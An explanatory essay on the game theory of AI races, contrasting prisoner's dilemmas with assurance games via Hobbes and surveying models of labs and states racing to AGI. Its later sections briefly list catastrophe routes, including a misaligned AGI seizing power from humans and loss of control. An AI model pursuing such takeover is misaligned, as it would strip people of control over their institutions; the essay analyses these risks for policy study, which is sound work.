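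The belief threshold shows how such a lemma could hold in a limited sense. Suppose a share d of the population is aggressive and always attacks. At best, all the other modest people hold back, and p = 1 − d. If this is below p*, a modest person does better by attacking, whatever the other modest people do. With Moehler's payoffs, this happens when more than a third of the population is aggressive.

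Schaefer and Sohn report that Chung can establish the lemma by assuming either that a significant share of the population is aggressive or that people place an arbitrarily high value on their own lives. The table of thresholds shows why the value of life matters. With S = −99, p* is 99%, so modest people will attack if more than one person in a hundred is aggressive.

Schaefer and Sohn don't think Hobbes placed unlimited value on life. In *De Homine*, he says that the pains of life can be so great that people count death among the goods. They also point out that people who valued their lives without limit would refuse to help anyone at the slightest risk to themselves. Chung could hardly accept this, since he rejects the idea that Hobbes's people are all selfish. Schaefer and Sohn conclude that Chung needs a substantial number of aggressive people after all.

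Even if Chung has enough of them, his lemma doesn't make attacking dominant in the sense that the prisoner's dilemma requires. The lemma assumes that a modest person doesn't know what kind of person he is facing. If he knew that the other person was modest and would hold back, he would hold back too, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma would still attack.

The older literature has a similar gap between argument and model. Gauthier and Kavka both chose the prisoner's dilemma as their model, although Schaefer and Sohn observe that both recognised that lovers of conquest play only a limited part in Hobbes's argument.

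Someone who thinks "I should attack, because he may attack me" acts the same way as someone who thinks "I should attack, whatever he does." The first person can go on attacking for years without learning that a neighbour would have held back. We therefore have to tell the two apart by their reasons, and Hobbes gives the reasons of the modest quite clearly.

### How distrust can spread

Schaefer and Sohn try to derive war as the only equilibrium even if nobody in the population loves conquest. They keep the material gains of a prisoner's dilemma. Each person gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 3 and the other gets 0. But people's preferences also depend on how equal the result is. A modest person's payoff is his own gain minus α times the difference between the two gains, where α ≥ 0 measures how modest he is.

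This gives R = 2, T = 3 − 3α, P = 1 and S = −3α. The fear condition always holds, but the greed condition holds only if α is below 1/3. For anyone above that level, the belief threshold is p* = (1 + 3α)/(6α). This falls as α rises, so the most modest people need the least assurance.

Nobody knows anyone else's α, but everyone knows how it is distributed. Suppose it is spread evenly from 0.2 to 1. One person in six has an α below 1/3 and will defect whatever happens, so nobody can expect more than 5/6 of the others to cooperate. People with an α below 0.5 need more than that, so they defect as well, leaving at most 62.5% of the population to cooperate. Even the most modest people, with an α of 1, need p to be at least 2/3, so reasoning alone leads everyone to defect before anyone has attacked.

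Schaefer and Sohn prove that when α is spread evenly from just below 1/3 up to 1, any share of people with α below 1/3, however small, destroys cooperation. These people aren't modest enough to give up a material gain, but they don't enjoy dominating others.

They do meet the greed condition, however. The model therefore shows that war doesn't require cruelty or a love of conquest, but it doesn't show that war can arise without greed in the technical sense. Schaefer and Sohn acknowledge that only Moehler's game has no players who would attack a peaceful opponent. The limit applies beyond their model, because universal peace is always an equilibrium if everyone has R > T and everyone knows it. For war to be the only equilibrium, some people must meet the greed condition, or others must suspect that they do.

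The result also depends on how modest the rest are. If α is spread evenly from 0.2 to 2 instead, the unravelling stops with five people in six still willing to cooperate. Schaefer and Sohn accept that partial cooperation can survive in some populations. In their rough description, the condition for total war is that people are not too altruistic. Hobbes isn't precise enough to settle whether his people meet it. He also doesn't describe the modest as disliking being better off than others, though Schaefer and Sohn show that their result doesn't depend on this account of modesty.

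Hobbes's text suggests that some of his people meet the greed condition but that the modest ones do not. Modest people attack because they fear the aggressive, and perhaps also because they fear one another. Attacking may well be their best reply to what they expect others to do, but it isn't dominant. This also changes the sovereign's role, because by punishing people who would attack a peaceful neighbour, he gives everyone else a reason to believe that holding back is safe.

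## The argument that AI labs must race

The argument for racing usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the game theory of AI races, quotes an influential version that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in 2024. He writes about the United States and China, not about labs, and doubts that an AI safety treaty between them would last. He argues that by the time both governments took AI seriously enough to worry about its dangers, they would also realise that a country a few months behind might never catch up. Either could then break out of the treaty by using AI to speed up its own AI research.

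Aschenbrenner mentions both "the incentive" to break out and "the fear that others will act on this incentive". The incentive is a reason to race even against a country that keeps to the treaty, as the greed condition requires, while the fear is a reason to race only against a country that might break it.

In a 2026 post that appears in the same essay, Hunter Ash adds a comparison with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and can fire back if attacked, so nobody gains by attacking. Ash argues that building AGI and firing it are the same act, and that a country that has held back from building it has no means to retaliate.

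### The premises

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing, but first they set out the case for it as well as they can. They have states in mind, usually the United States. In their reconstruction, the case rests on four assumptions:

1. Someone can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors don't will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate everyone else.
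3. A country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other actor is already racing or is likely to.

People who argue for racing add three supporting arguments. AGI that does what its developers intend could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, so it is better to have it early. Safety research may need more capable systems, both to study and to do some of the research, so slowing down could slow it too. AI that improves AI could turn a small lead into a large one very quickly.

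A lab can make the same argument about a competing company instead of China. It then has to replace national security with something a company cares about, such as profit, influence over the technology, or keeping AGI away from people it considers careless.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the racing view with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0.

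Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the fourth assumption by saying that if other actors had no plans to build AGI rapidly, there would be no urgent need to race. This doesn't fit this matrix well, because a dominant strategy doesn't depend on what anyone else does. On that explanation, someone who holds the racing view would be willing to slow down if the others did, like a player in an assurance game.

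### A first strike and a faster lab

The comparison with Hobbes looks close when we put the outcomes side by side. The numbers are those of the racing view.

| Payoff | Value | Hobbes's people | AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: you defect, the other cooperates | 4 | You master a neighbour who was holding back | You reach the most capable AI first while your rivals hold back |
| R: both cooperate | 3 | Peace | Everyone slows down and keeps the business they already have |
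| P: both defect | 2 | War | Everyone races, nobody is sure of winning, and there is less time for safety |
| S: you cooperate, the other defects | 0 | You lose your goods, liberty or life | Rivals pass you, and you lose customers, staff and influence |

The comparison is weakest in the T and S rows. A successful first strike removes the person who might have attacked you, but a lab that releases a better model leaves its rivals with their researchers, data centres and most of their money, and they can release a better one within a year. Being overtaken is also less final than being killed. A lab that can't raise money without a leading model may go out of business, but its owners and staff will survive.

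If the race is an assurance game, the smaller the gap between P and S, the less confident a lab must be that its rivals will hold back before it does so itself. A lab that expects to survive being overtaken can therefore hold back on weaker evidence than Hobbes's modest man would need.

Labs in the same country are also subject to a common power, which people in Hobbes's natural condition by definition lack. A government that can punish theft can in principle punish reckless development. The comparison fits labs in rival countries better, or the countries themselves.

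The simple game also offers only two choices, while labs can choose among many speeds. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models labs that choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a lab halves its research share from 50% to 25%, this period lengthens only from 18 months to 22.1, partly because the lab's stock of computing power keeps growing. Three racing labs get through the period in 18 months, but it would take 69 months if all three chose the research share that would be best for them as a group.

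At that jointly best pace, each of Gan's labs would gain by going somewhat faster, because it would improve its odds of winning the commercial prize while bearing only part of the danger it adds. This incentive is the closest equivalent of the greed condition in a model with many speeds. But it is only a reason to go a little faster than a cautious rival, not to go at full speed. When one of Gan's labs slows to the jointly best pace, its rivals also slow part of the way.

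*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the paper finds that a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too. If full speed were the dominant strategy for those competitors, they would not slow down in response.

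A race between three labs also differs from Hobbes's war of everyone against everyone because its risks fall on billions of people who are not players and have no say in it. Gan's jointly best pace is best only for the labs, because he leaves out benefits to customers and any losses outside the labs. The public might prefer an even slower pace.

Labs may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. If labs collect most of the gains from speed while bystanders bear most of the risk, the labs might prefer a race by everyone to restraint by everyone. Game theorists call this situation deadlock, and calling it a prisoner's dilemma would wrongly suggest that the labs would all prefer restraint.

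A lead would be much more like a first strike if it let the leader stop its rivals. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes in its model that the first superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) can defeat any later one or stop anyone from building one. Under that assumption, winning is a kind of conquest, and T and S are about as far apart as they are for Hobbes's people.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AGI would give anyone such power so easily. If AI improves gradually, the leader may need to be fifteen steps ahead rather than one. Such a lead is hard to keep, because rivals can train their own models on the leader's outputs and a capable state can steal the model itself. On a common five-level scale of security, AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3, while only level 5 would keep out a determined and well-resourced state. States could also sabotage or bomb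 the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI which rapidly improves itself could open up a large gap, but they think it would also make it more likely that nobody controls the result.

They don't consider any of this conclusive, but they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. Racing is then no longer dominant. The size of the reduction is their judgement, but the change shows how much the argument for racing depends on the value of a lead.

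### What "others will build it anyway" supports

Labs and governments most often defend racing by saying that if they stop, others will build advanced AI anyway. If the others are certain to race, a lab that would rather take part than watch prefers P to S, so it meets the fear condition. This doesn't establish whether the lab prefers T to R, because those are its payoffs when rivals hold back, and under this argument's premise none will.

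The fear condition holds in both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma. A lab that would prefer to stop if everyone else did can still sincerely say "others will build it anyway." To show that racing is dominant, a lab also needs a reason to race when it knows its rivals will hold back.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model that separates the two conditions. In it, two states each choose either a baseline speed or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower state is first with probability x, where x < ½. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

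The two conditions then depend on these differences:

T − R = (½ − x)(A − B) − c

P − S = (½ − x)(A − B)

A state that improves its chances of being first gains (½ − x)(A − B) in expectation. In P − S, c cancels out because the rival has already accelerated, so both states incur it whatever the slower one does. The fear condition therefore holds as long as being first is worth more than being second. The greed condition holds only if the gain is larger than c.

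Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and the slower state has a one in four chance of being first. Accelerating then gains a state 2. If c is 1, the payoffs are T = 7, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, they are T = 5, R = 6, P = 3 and S = 1, which is an assurance game. In both games, each state can truthfully say that it has to accelerate because the other will.

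Stressing how terrible losing would be doesn't help the argument either. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the payoff for losing doesn't affect which of the two games the players are in, because a player can't lose to a rival who isn't racing. A worse defeat raises the belief threshold, but it gives no player a reason to race against a rival who is certain to hold back.

News reports use the term "prisoner's dilemma" just as loosely. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the labs' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but a lab or country that slows down alone risks defeat. This description covers R > P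 and the danger of ending up with S, but it leaves out what a lab would do if its rivals had already slowed down, so it would also fit an assurance game.

"Others will build it anyway" can be a good reason to race even if racing is not a dominant strategy. If a lab's rivals will race whatever it does, and taking part is better than watching, then racing is its best reply. But the lab's case then depends on a prediction about its rivals, and evidence can count against that prediction. The prediction is easier to defend when there are several labs, because only one other lab has to build the technology. That lab may itself be racing because it fears the others.

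Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race, by convincing them that they have to, and so could cause the race that is supposed to justify it. They don't think any actor is certain to race.

### Reasons to race against a rival that holds back

The most obvious reason is profit, since a lab that keeps improving its models while its competitors stand still can take their customers. The lab would have to show that this is worth more to it than universal restraint, after counting its own share of any added danger. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops developing still earns money from the technology it has already built, although a rival that continues may erode those earnings. If both stop, both keep their current business.

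The profit argument also assumes that being first is profitable. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can push firms to release AI too early, but also that firms may wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. In the second case, a rival's caution gives a firm no reason to rush, because each firm would rather let the other go first. Still, if we ignore the danger, profit makes the greed condition fairly easy to believe, because companies usually pursue the customers of a competitor that has stopped improving its product.

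If a lead can provide a decisive advantage, T is larger still. But a lab might want the power to stop its rivals for different reasons. If it fears that they could start racing again next year, it resembles Hobbes's modest man, who subdues a harmless neighbour to be ready for someone else, and a guarantee of lasting restraint would satisfy it. A lab that wants to decide the future by itself, or to spread its own values, meets the greed condition however reliable its rivals are.

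Many people in the field believe they are more careful than their competitors. A lab that believes this may think that AGI is dangerous in anyone's hands but less dangerous in its own, and that staying at the frontier also lets it do safety research and influence regulation. This is a serious argument, but it assumes that a less careful rival is building AGI. If that rival has stopped, being more careful is not enough to justify continuing, and the lab must show that building AGI now, alone and carefully, is better than nobody building it yet.

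The supporting arguments about early benefits and safety research do apply to a lab whose rivals hold back. If AGI would save many lives, each year of delay means more lives lost, whoever else is working on it. If safety research needs more capable systems, somebody has to build them. But these arguments also make a universal race more attractive relative to universal restraint. If they are strong enough, the race is better for every lab (P is greater than R), and the labs are in deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who uses these arguments to show that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma therefore has to claim that speed is valuable enough to justify racing alone, but not enough to make a race by everyone better than a pause by everyone.

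### How models can assume the race

A formal model can help decide whether labs prefer racing alone to restraint by all only if it allows both possibilities. Some models don't let any lab hold back completely.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest and best-known models of an AI race. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures how much it minds losing to a safe rival.

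In the model, no team can stay out of the race, and one of them builds the AI even if they all take full precautions. Taking full precautions is therefore more like developing slowly than like stopping, and the model doesn't cover what a team would do if it could choose a world without the AI.

Cutting corners still isn't always the best choice. When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, the equilibrium level of safety is μ/(en) if μ is less than en, and 1 otherwise. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each takes half of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is one half. If μ is instead 2 or more, capability matters so much more than haste that both teams take full precautions. Neither would gain by cutting corners against a careful rival, so the greed condition fails.

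The model also applies to the argument from a lab's own care. A team with e = 0, which doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, takes risks only in response to a reckless rival. If the rival takes full precautions, the team does best by doing the same, since it then gets 1 for certain. But if μ is 1 and the rival takes no precautions, a fully careful team can never win, and disaster is certain. The team then does best by cutting its own safety to 1/3, which gives it some chance of winning with a safe AI.

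Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also model firms choosing between speed and safety. They find that once there are more than a certain number of firms, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda, a co-author, told the University of Chicago that firms do this "Because other firms are racing." She reasons that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it might as well try to win. This again compares P with S, taking part with staying out while the others race, so it gives a firm no reason to start a race that nobody else has joined.

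Gan's model assumes a race in another way. He assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then calculates how strongly they must respond to the commercial prize to choose that share, rather than estimating their response from evidence. His result that competition for the prize explains most of the racing therefore applies to labs he has already assumed to be racing at that speed. If the period he studies would last less than about 13 months at full speed, labs in his model won't choose to spend half their computing power on research, however strongly they respond to the prize.

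Other work uses the prisoner's dilemma only as a starting point. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a June RAND paper about the United States and China, Root (2026) begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth but both countries sabotage each other. He then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds the accumulating risk of catastrophe. This order matters for interpreting the paper because the initial prisoner's dilemma describes a race without that risk.

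In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) test how AI models behave in dangerous situations that involve more than one party. They give capability races as an example of the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as an example of the stag hunt. To build the test, they had GPT-5.1 go through 1,612 entries in a database of AI risks and pick which of six games could describe each one. It found 604 that involved strategic choices and assigned them an average of about three games each. They then told it what payoffs each game required and had it write a scenario for each pairing of risk and game.

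One scenario casts the reader as a defence minister who must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. The text states that the minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival holds back, so the greed condition is written into the scenario. Cobben and colleagues checked that nearly all their scenarios have the payoff order of a prisoner's dilemma, as a test of behaviour in such dilemmas requires. This check doesn't show whether real races have that order. Most of the risks fitted several games, which suggests that a short description of a race usually doesn't establish its payoff order.

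Fudenberg and Koh let each of their two firms stop for good at any time, an option many of these models leave out. Once both have stopped, the danger is over. They assume that a firm's profits always rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, so racing would be dominant from the start if there were no risk of disaster. If the risk is low relative to the profit from going further, a firm still continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is high enough, it stops if and only if its rival stops.

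## How the risk of catastrophe changes the ranking of racing and restraint

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop when their rival stops, but only if the risk of disaster is high enough. This threshold depends on what a player would gain by winning and lose in a disaster. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple model for calculating it for two players, such as the United States and China or two labs.

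### The threshold for racing alone

Each player chooses once whether to build superintelligence. W is the payoff for winning with an AI that does what its builder intends, and L is the payoff for losing to such an AI. D is the payoff if the winner loses control of its AI, which ruins both players. The chance of that, once somebody has built the AI, is the disaster probability q. If nobody builds it, nothing changes and both players get R = 0. If both race, each has an even chance of being first. The other payoffs are then

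T = (1 − q)W + qD

S = (1 − q)L + qD

P = (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD

Since R is zero, the greed condition holds when T is positive, which means that (1 − q)W is larger than q|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss in a disaster. Solving for q gives the threshold

q* = W / (W + |D|).

Below q*, a player does better by racing even if its rival is certain to hold back. Above q*, a player does better by holding back if its rival does too.

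Suppose W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, so that a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. Then q* = 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

| q | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | −1.80 | On the boundary |
| 0.20 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Assurance game |

At q = 0.05, a lone racer has a 95% chance of gaining 1 and a 5% chance of losing 9, for an average gain of 0.5. At q = 0.2, the average is a loss of 1, so a player who trusts its rival would rather not build the AI.

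Players who don't trust each other may still race. P − S is (1 − q)(W − L)/2, which is positive as long as winning is better than losing and disaster isn't certain, so the fear condition holds on both sides of q*. Just above q*, restraint requires a great deal of trust. At q = 0.11, a player should hold back only if it is at least 90% sure that its rival will, while at q = 0.2 it needs to be only 44% sure. A small rise in risk can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without changing what the players do.

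L doesn't appear in q* because a lab can't lose to a rival that isn't building anything. If losing is ten times as bad (L = −10), then at q = 0.2 racing alone is still worth −1 and mutual restraint 0, but the belief threshold rises from 44% to 81%.

Hunter Ash, who argued that building AGI is like firing a nuclear weapon, thought that restraint could work only if the chance of disaster was well above 50%. In this model, that is true only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good. If a disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold q* is 1%. The essay also finds that Ash's example, nuclear weapons, is an assurance game when neither side can destroy all of the other's missiles. The essay assigns payoffs of 0 if nobody fires, −2 for firing first, −4 if both fire, and −5 for being hit without having fired. At q = 0.2, the payoffs in the AI race have the same order.

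### Deadlock, harmony and the cost of waiting

With W = 1 and L = −1, the gains and losses from a race cancel out on average, leaving only the risk of disaster, so both labs prefer mutual restraint to a race however small that risk is. This changes if losing is less bad than winning is good. If a losing lab ends up no worse off than it is today, L = 0. Each lab then prefers a race to mutual restraint when q is below 5.3%, which is deadlock. Between 5.3% and 10%, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10% they are in an assurance game.

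A lead has a similar effect. If L is −1 but one lab has a 75% chance of winning when both race, that lab prefers a race to mutual restraint as long as q is below 0.053, while its weaker rival never prefers a race. At q = 0.05, an offer of mutual restraint would therefore appeal only to the lab that is behind.

In this model, harmony, in which restraint is dominant, appears only at q = 1, when any race is certain to end in disaster. This is because the first superintelligence is assumed to stop all later ones, so a second racer adds no danger. In a reply to a comment, the essay's author accepts that harmony would be much more common if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster.

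Suppose, with the same payoffs, that both racers finish and that each AI independently has a 20% chance of ruining everyone. The chance of disaster is then 36% if both race and 20% if only one does. Against a racer, racing is worth −3.24 and holding back is worth −2.60, so the fear condition fails. The greed condition also fails, since a lone racer still gets −1. With these payoffs, restraint becomes dominant once each AI's risk exceeds about 11%. This version may fit today's labs better, because a company that releases a powerful model doesn't normally prevent its competitors from finishing theirs. If it does fit, "others will build it anyway" is a poor reason for a lab to add another dangerous system.

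Restraint can also be costly. People may die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure, and a lab that has borrowed heavily to build data centres may not survive a long pause. If mutual restraint costs each player k, then R = −k and the threshold rises:

q* = (W + k) / (W + |D|).

In the example, a delay penalty (k) of 0.5 raises q* from 10% to 15%, and a penalty of 1 raises it to 20%. The penalty can also produce deadlock, in which both players prefer a race to restraint. With k = 0.5 and L = −1, this happens if q is below 5.6%. Someone who thinks delay is very harmful can therefore defend racing at a risk others would find unacceptable, though part of that defence is the claim that a race would be better than a pause for everybody.

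### Why models of states disagree

In RAND's model of two states, by Abraham and colleagues, accelerating is dominant only if its expected gain exceeds the added danger, c. They conclude that the United States and China will face a prisoner's dilemma if both judge that the advantage of being first outweighs the risks, and that cooperation becomes possible if both come to judge that the risks are greater.

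In this model, the payoff for losing does affect the greed condition. Suppose again that being first is worth 10, that the slower state has a one in four chance of being first, and that c is 1. A state races against a cautious rival if being second is worth 2. If being second is worth 8, the state gains 0.5 by accelerating but loses 1, so it holds back.

Abraham and colleagues assume that one of the states will certainly develop AGI. If both go slowly, each still has an even chance of coming second and can reduce that chance by racing. In the simple model, if both show restraint, nobody builds the AI, so nobody comes second. Fear of losing can therefore be a reason to break an agreement to go slowly, but not an agreement to stop that the other side is certain to keep.

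Abraham and colleagues also assume that the danger is the same whether one state accelerates or both do, which they list as a limitation of the model. If the second state to accelerate added enough danger, it would do better to stay slow, so even the fear condition would fail.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more confident that states are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They assume, as the case for racing does, that the first state to build superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. A state that wants only to survive gains little by winning, because it would have survived anyway if nobody had built the AI. In the simple model, this means W is close to zero, and so is q*. Almost any risk of disaster then makes such a state prefer mutual restraint to racing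 alone.

Their main example nevertheless shows a state racing to survive. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. If it were sure that China would not build, it would hold back to avoid the 10% risk. On these numbers, it would have to be at least 90% sure of China's restraint to hold back.

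Katzke and Futerman also give a payoff grid, with 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. The grid matches their description only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a government that is more than 11% sure its rival will hold back. Both examples are assurance games, but a government that needs to be 90% sure of its rival requires far better means of inspection than one that needs to be 11% sure.

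Katzke and Futerman argue that a loss of control is more likely if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, though they don't estimate how likely it is. To defeat every rival, an AI would have to improve so fast that nobody else could keep up, and its developers would then have very little time to learn how to control it. If they are right, W and q are not independent, and anyone who defends racing by pointing to an enormous prize must also accept that the risk is higher. The argument is weaker if the leader pulls ahead slowly, but rivals would then have time to notice and interfere.

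The simple model leaves out two dangers. A nuclear power that expects to be at another state's mercy might attack that state's data centres first. And the few people in control of a superintelligence could use it to overthrow their own democracy, a danger that remains even if the system does exactly what they want. These dangers may affect labs' payoffs differently from states' payoffs. A lab doesn't have to fear being bombed by a rival company, though a foreign government could attack it. And the people who gain power might see the outcome as a victory even if it is a disaster for their democracy.

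### A pause that still has a winner

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose between racing and a moratorium, a temporary halt to make development as safe as possible. They assume that an AI built by a racing state has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and that one built by a pausing state has no chance of causing one. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

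A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the winner takes everything. The model also includes one state's lead over the other and a measure of technological uncertainty, σ. The larger σ is, the less a given gain in speed improves a state's chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds for each state. Above the lower one, a catastrophe is bad enough that the state pauses if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it pauses even if its rival races. For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these values of C:

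| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Below both thresholds, racing is dominant. Between them, the states are in an assurance game, and above both, restraint is dominant. In the first row, a catastrophe has to be only 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good before a state would join a moratorium that it trusts its rival to keep. In the simple model, a risk of 15% would require a disaster more than five times as bad as winning is good. (The scales aren't identical, because Roussel and colleagues place zero at total defeat and the simple model places it at a world without superintelligence.)

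Restraint is so attractive here because a state that pauses can still win, whereas in the simple model a player that holds back gives up the prize. If both states pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe victory. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning to 82%, a gain of 32 percentage points, but its victory would then carry a 15% risk of catastrophe.

The result doesn't depend heavily on the assumed 15% risk from racing. If the risk is only 5%, the lower threshold in the first row rises from 1.6 to 2.9. It doesn't rise further because Roussel and colleagues assume that safety slows development, so a state that takes fewer risks also gains less by racing. The assumption that a pause removes all risk may matter more. If states that pause still eventually build a dangerous system, only the difference in risk counts against racing.

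States with unequal capabilities can end up in what Roussel and colleagues call "subversion", in which the leader pauses and the other state races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time at equal speeds, the winner takes everything and σ = 0.1. If C is 3, the leader does best by pausing whatever its rival does. The weaker state does best by racing whatever the leader does, since this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Only the weaker state meets the greed condition, so reassurance from the leader would not change its choice.

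Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about losing control of AI has grown since 2023, and that a moratorium may therefore be closer to serving states' interests than people assume. But *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language version of the paper from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, accepts that major powers still seem to expect more benefit than harm from racing. The evidence of growing concern also consists largely of open letters, summits, new safety institutes and opinion polls, none of which measures how a government would weigh a catastrophe against supremacy.

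Other writers expect states to race even when the risk is high. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI even though both acknowledge that it could cause a global catastrophe. Standard investment theory would predict delay under so much uncertainty, but in Tan's model each state tries to act before the other. A Lowy Institute article uses the same idea to argue that states will race even if catastrophe is likely, because they consider guaranteed defeat worse.

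However, stopping guarantees defeat only if the rival keeps going. The Lowy Institute article therefore compares P, the payoff when both race, with S, the payoff for stopping while the rival races. Its argument could be right even if the two states are in an assurance game.

The fact that states or companies are racing does not prove that racing is good for them. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares them to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so seeing other cities pull theirs in is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest one.

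In the Trojan horse comparison, unlike in the simple model, the disaster strikes only the city that takes in the horse. An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone. Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven emphasises this shared danger as a reason for states to prefer a moratorium, and the danger does lower the value of racing alone. But it also weakens the case for staying out of a race that has already started, since a state that stays out is still exposed to the disaster. If a disaster struck only the state that built the AI, then with the worked example's payoffs, holding back would be the best reply even to a racing rival once q was above 18%.

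### Whether racing serves the racer

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even the likely winner of a race to AGI would be better off avoiding one. For much of the argument, they grant that AGI would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else. They write mainly about states, but several of their arguments also apply to companies.

AGI could lead to catastrophe in several ways. An AGI with the wrong goals could take power from humans. People could use an obedient AGI to seize power themselves. A state could start a war to stop a rival from finishing its system. A series of smaller shocks could add up to a collapse. People could also hand over more and more decisions to AI until they no longer controlled their own institutions. Technical work on making AI follow its developers' intentions directly addresses only the first risk. The others could also happen long after the race was over.

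If these dangers are largely independent, a player can think each one unlikely and still put the overall risk above q*. Five independent dangers of 3% each give a 14% chance of at least one catastrophe, which in the worked example is enough to rule out racing against a rival that holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't assign probabilities, and they note that some of the dangers may be negatively related. For example, an AGI that reliably obeys its owners is less likely to take over but easier to misuse.

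They pay particular attention to nuclear war. States currently deter nuclear attacks by being able to strike back. AI could help an attacker find submarines and mobile missiles, and swarms of autonomous weapons could disable command systems. Faster military decisions would leave less time to correct a false alarm. A race would worsen these dangers by increasing hostility and leaving less time to negotiate.

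Many of the remedies are also slow. Legislatures need time to pass laws, rivals to agree on treaties, and institutions to adapt. Better AI might help with some of this, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it could speed up these processes enough to keep pace with a race.

They make a similar point about technical safety research, which supporters of racing say will advance along with AI. Much of this research consists of tests that show whether a system is dangerous. A developer under too much competitive pressure to stop has little use for such a test, because it will go ahead whatever the result. Racing also gives researchers less time to study each generation of systems before a more powerful one replaces it. Doubling the speed of development halves that time. Even if safety research needs more capable systems, researchers would still get them under restraint and would have longer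 to work with them.

Because of these arguments, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for mutual racing in their matrix from 2 to 1. They keep the payoff for racing alone at 4, so racing is still dominant. It stops being dominant only later, when they question how much power a lead would bring. But many of the dangers they describe would also threaten a lone racer, and in the simple model the risk lowers T as well as P.

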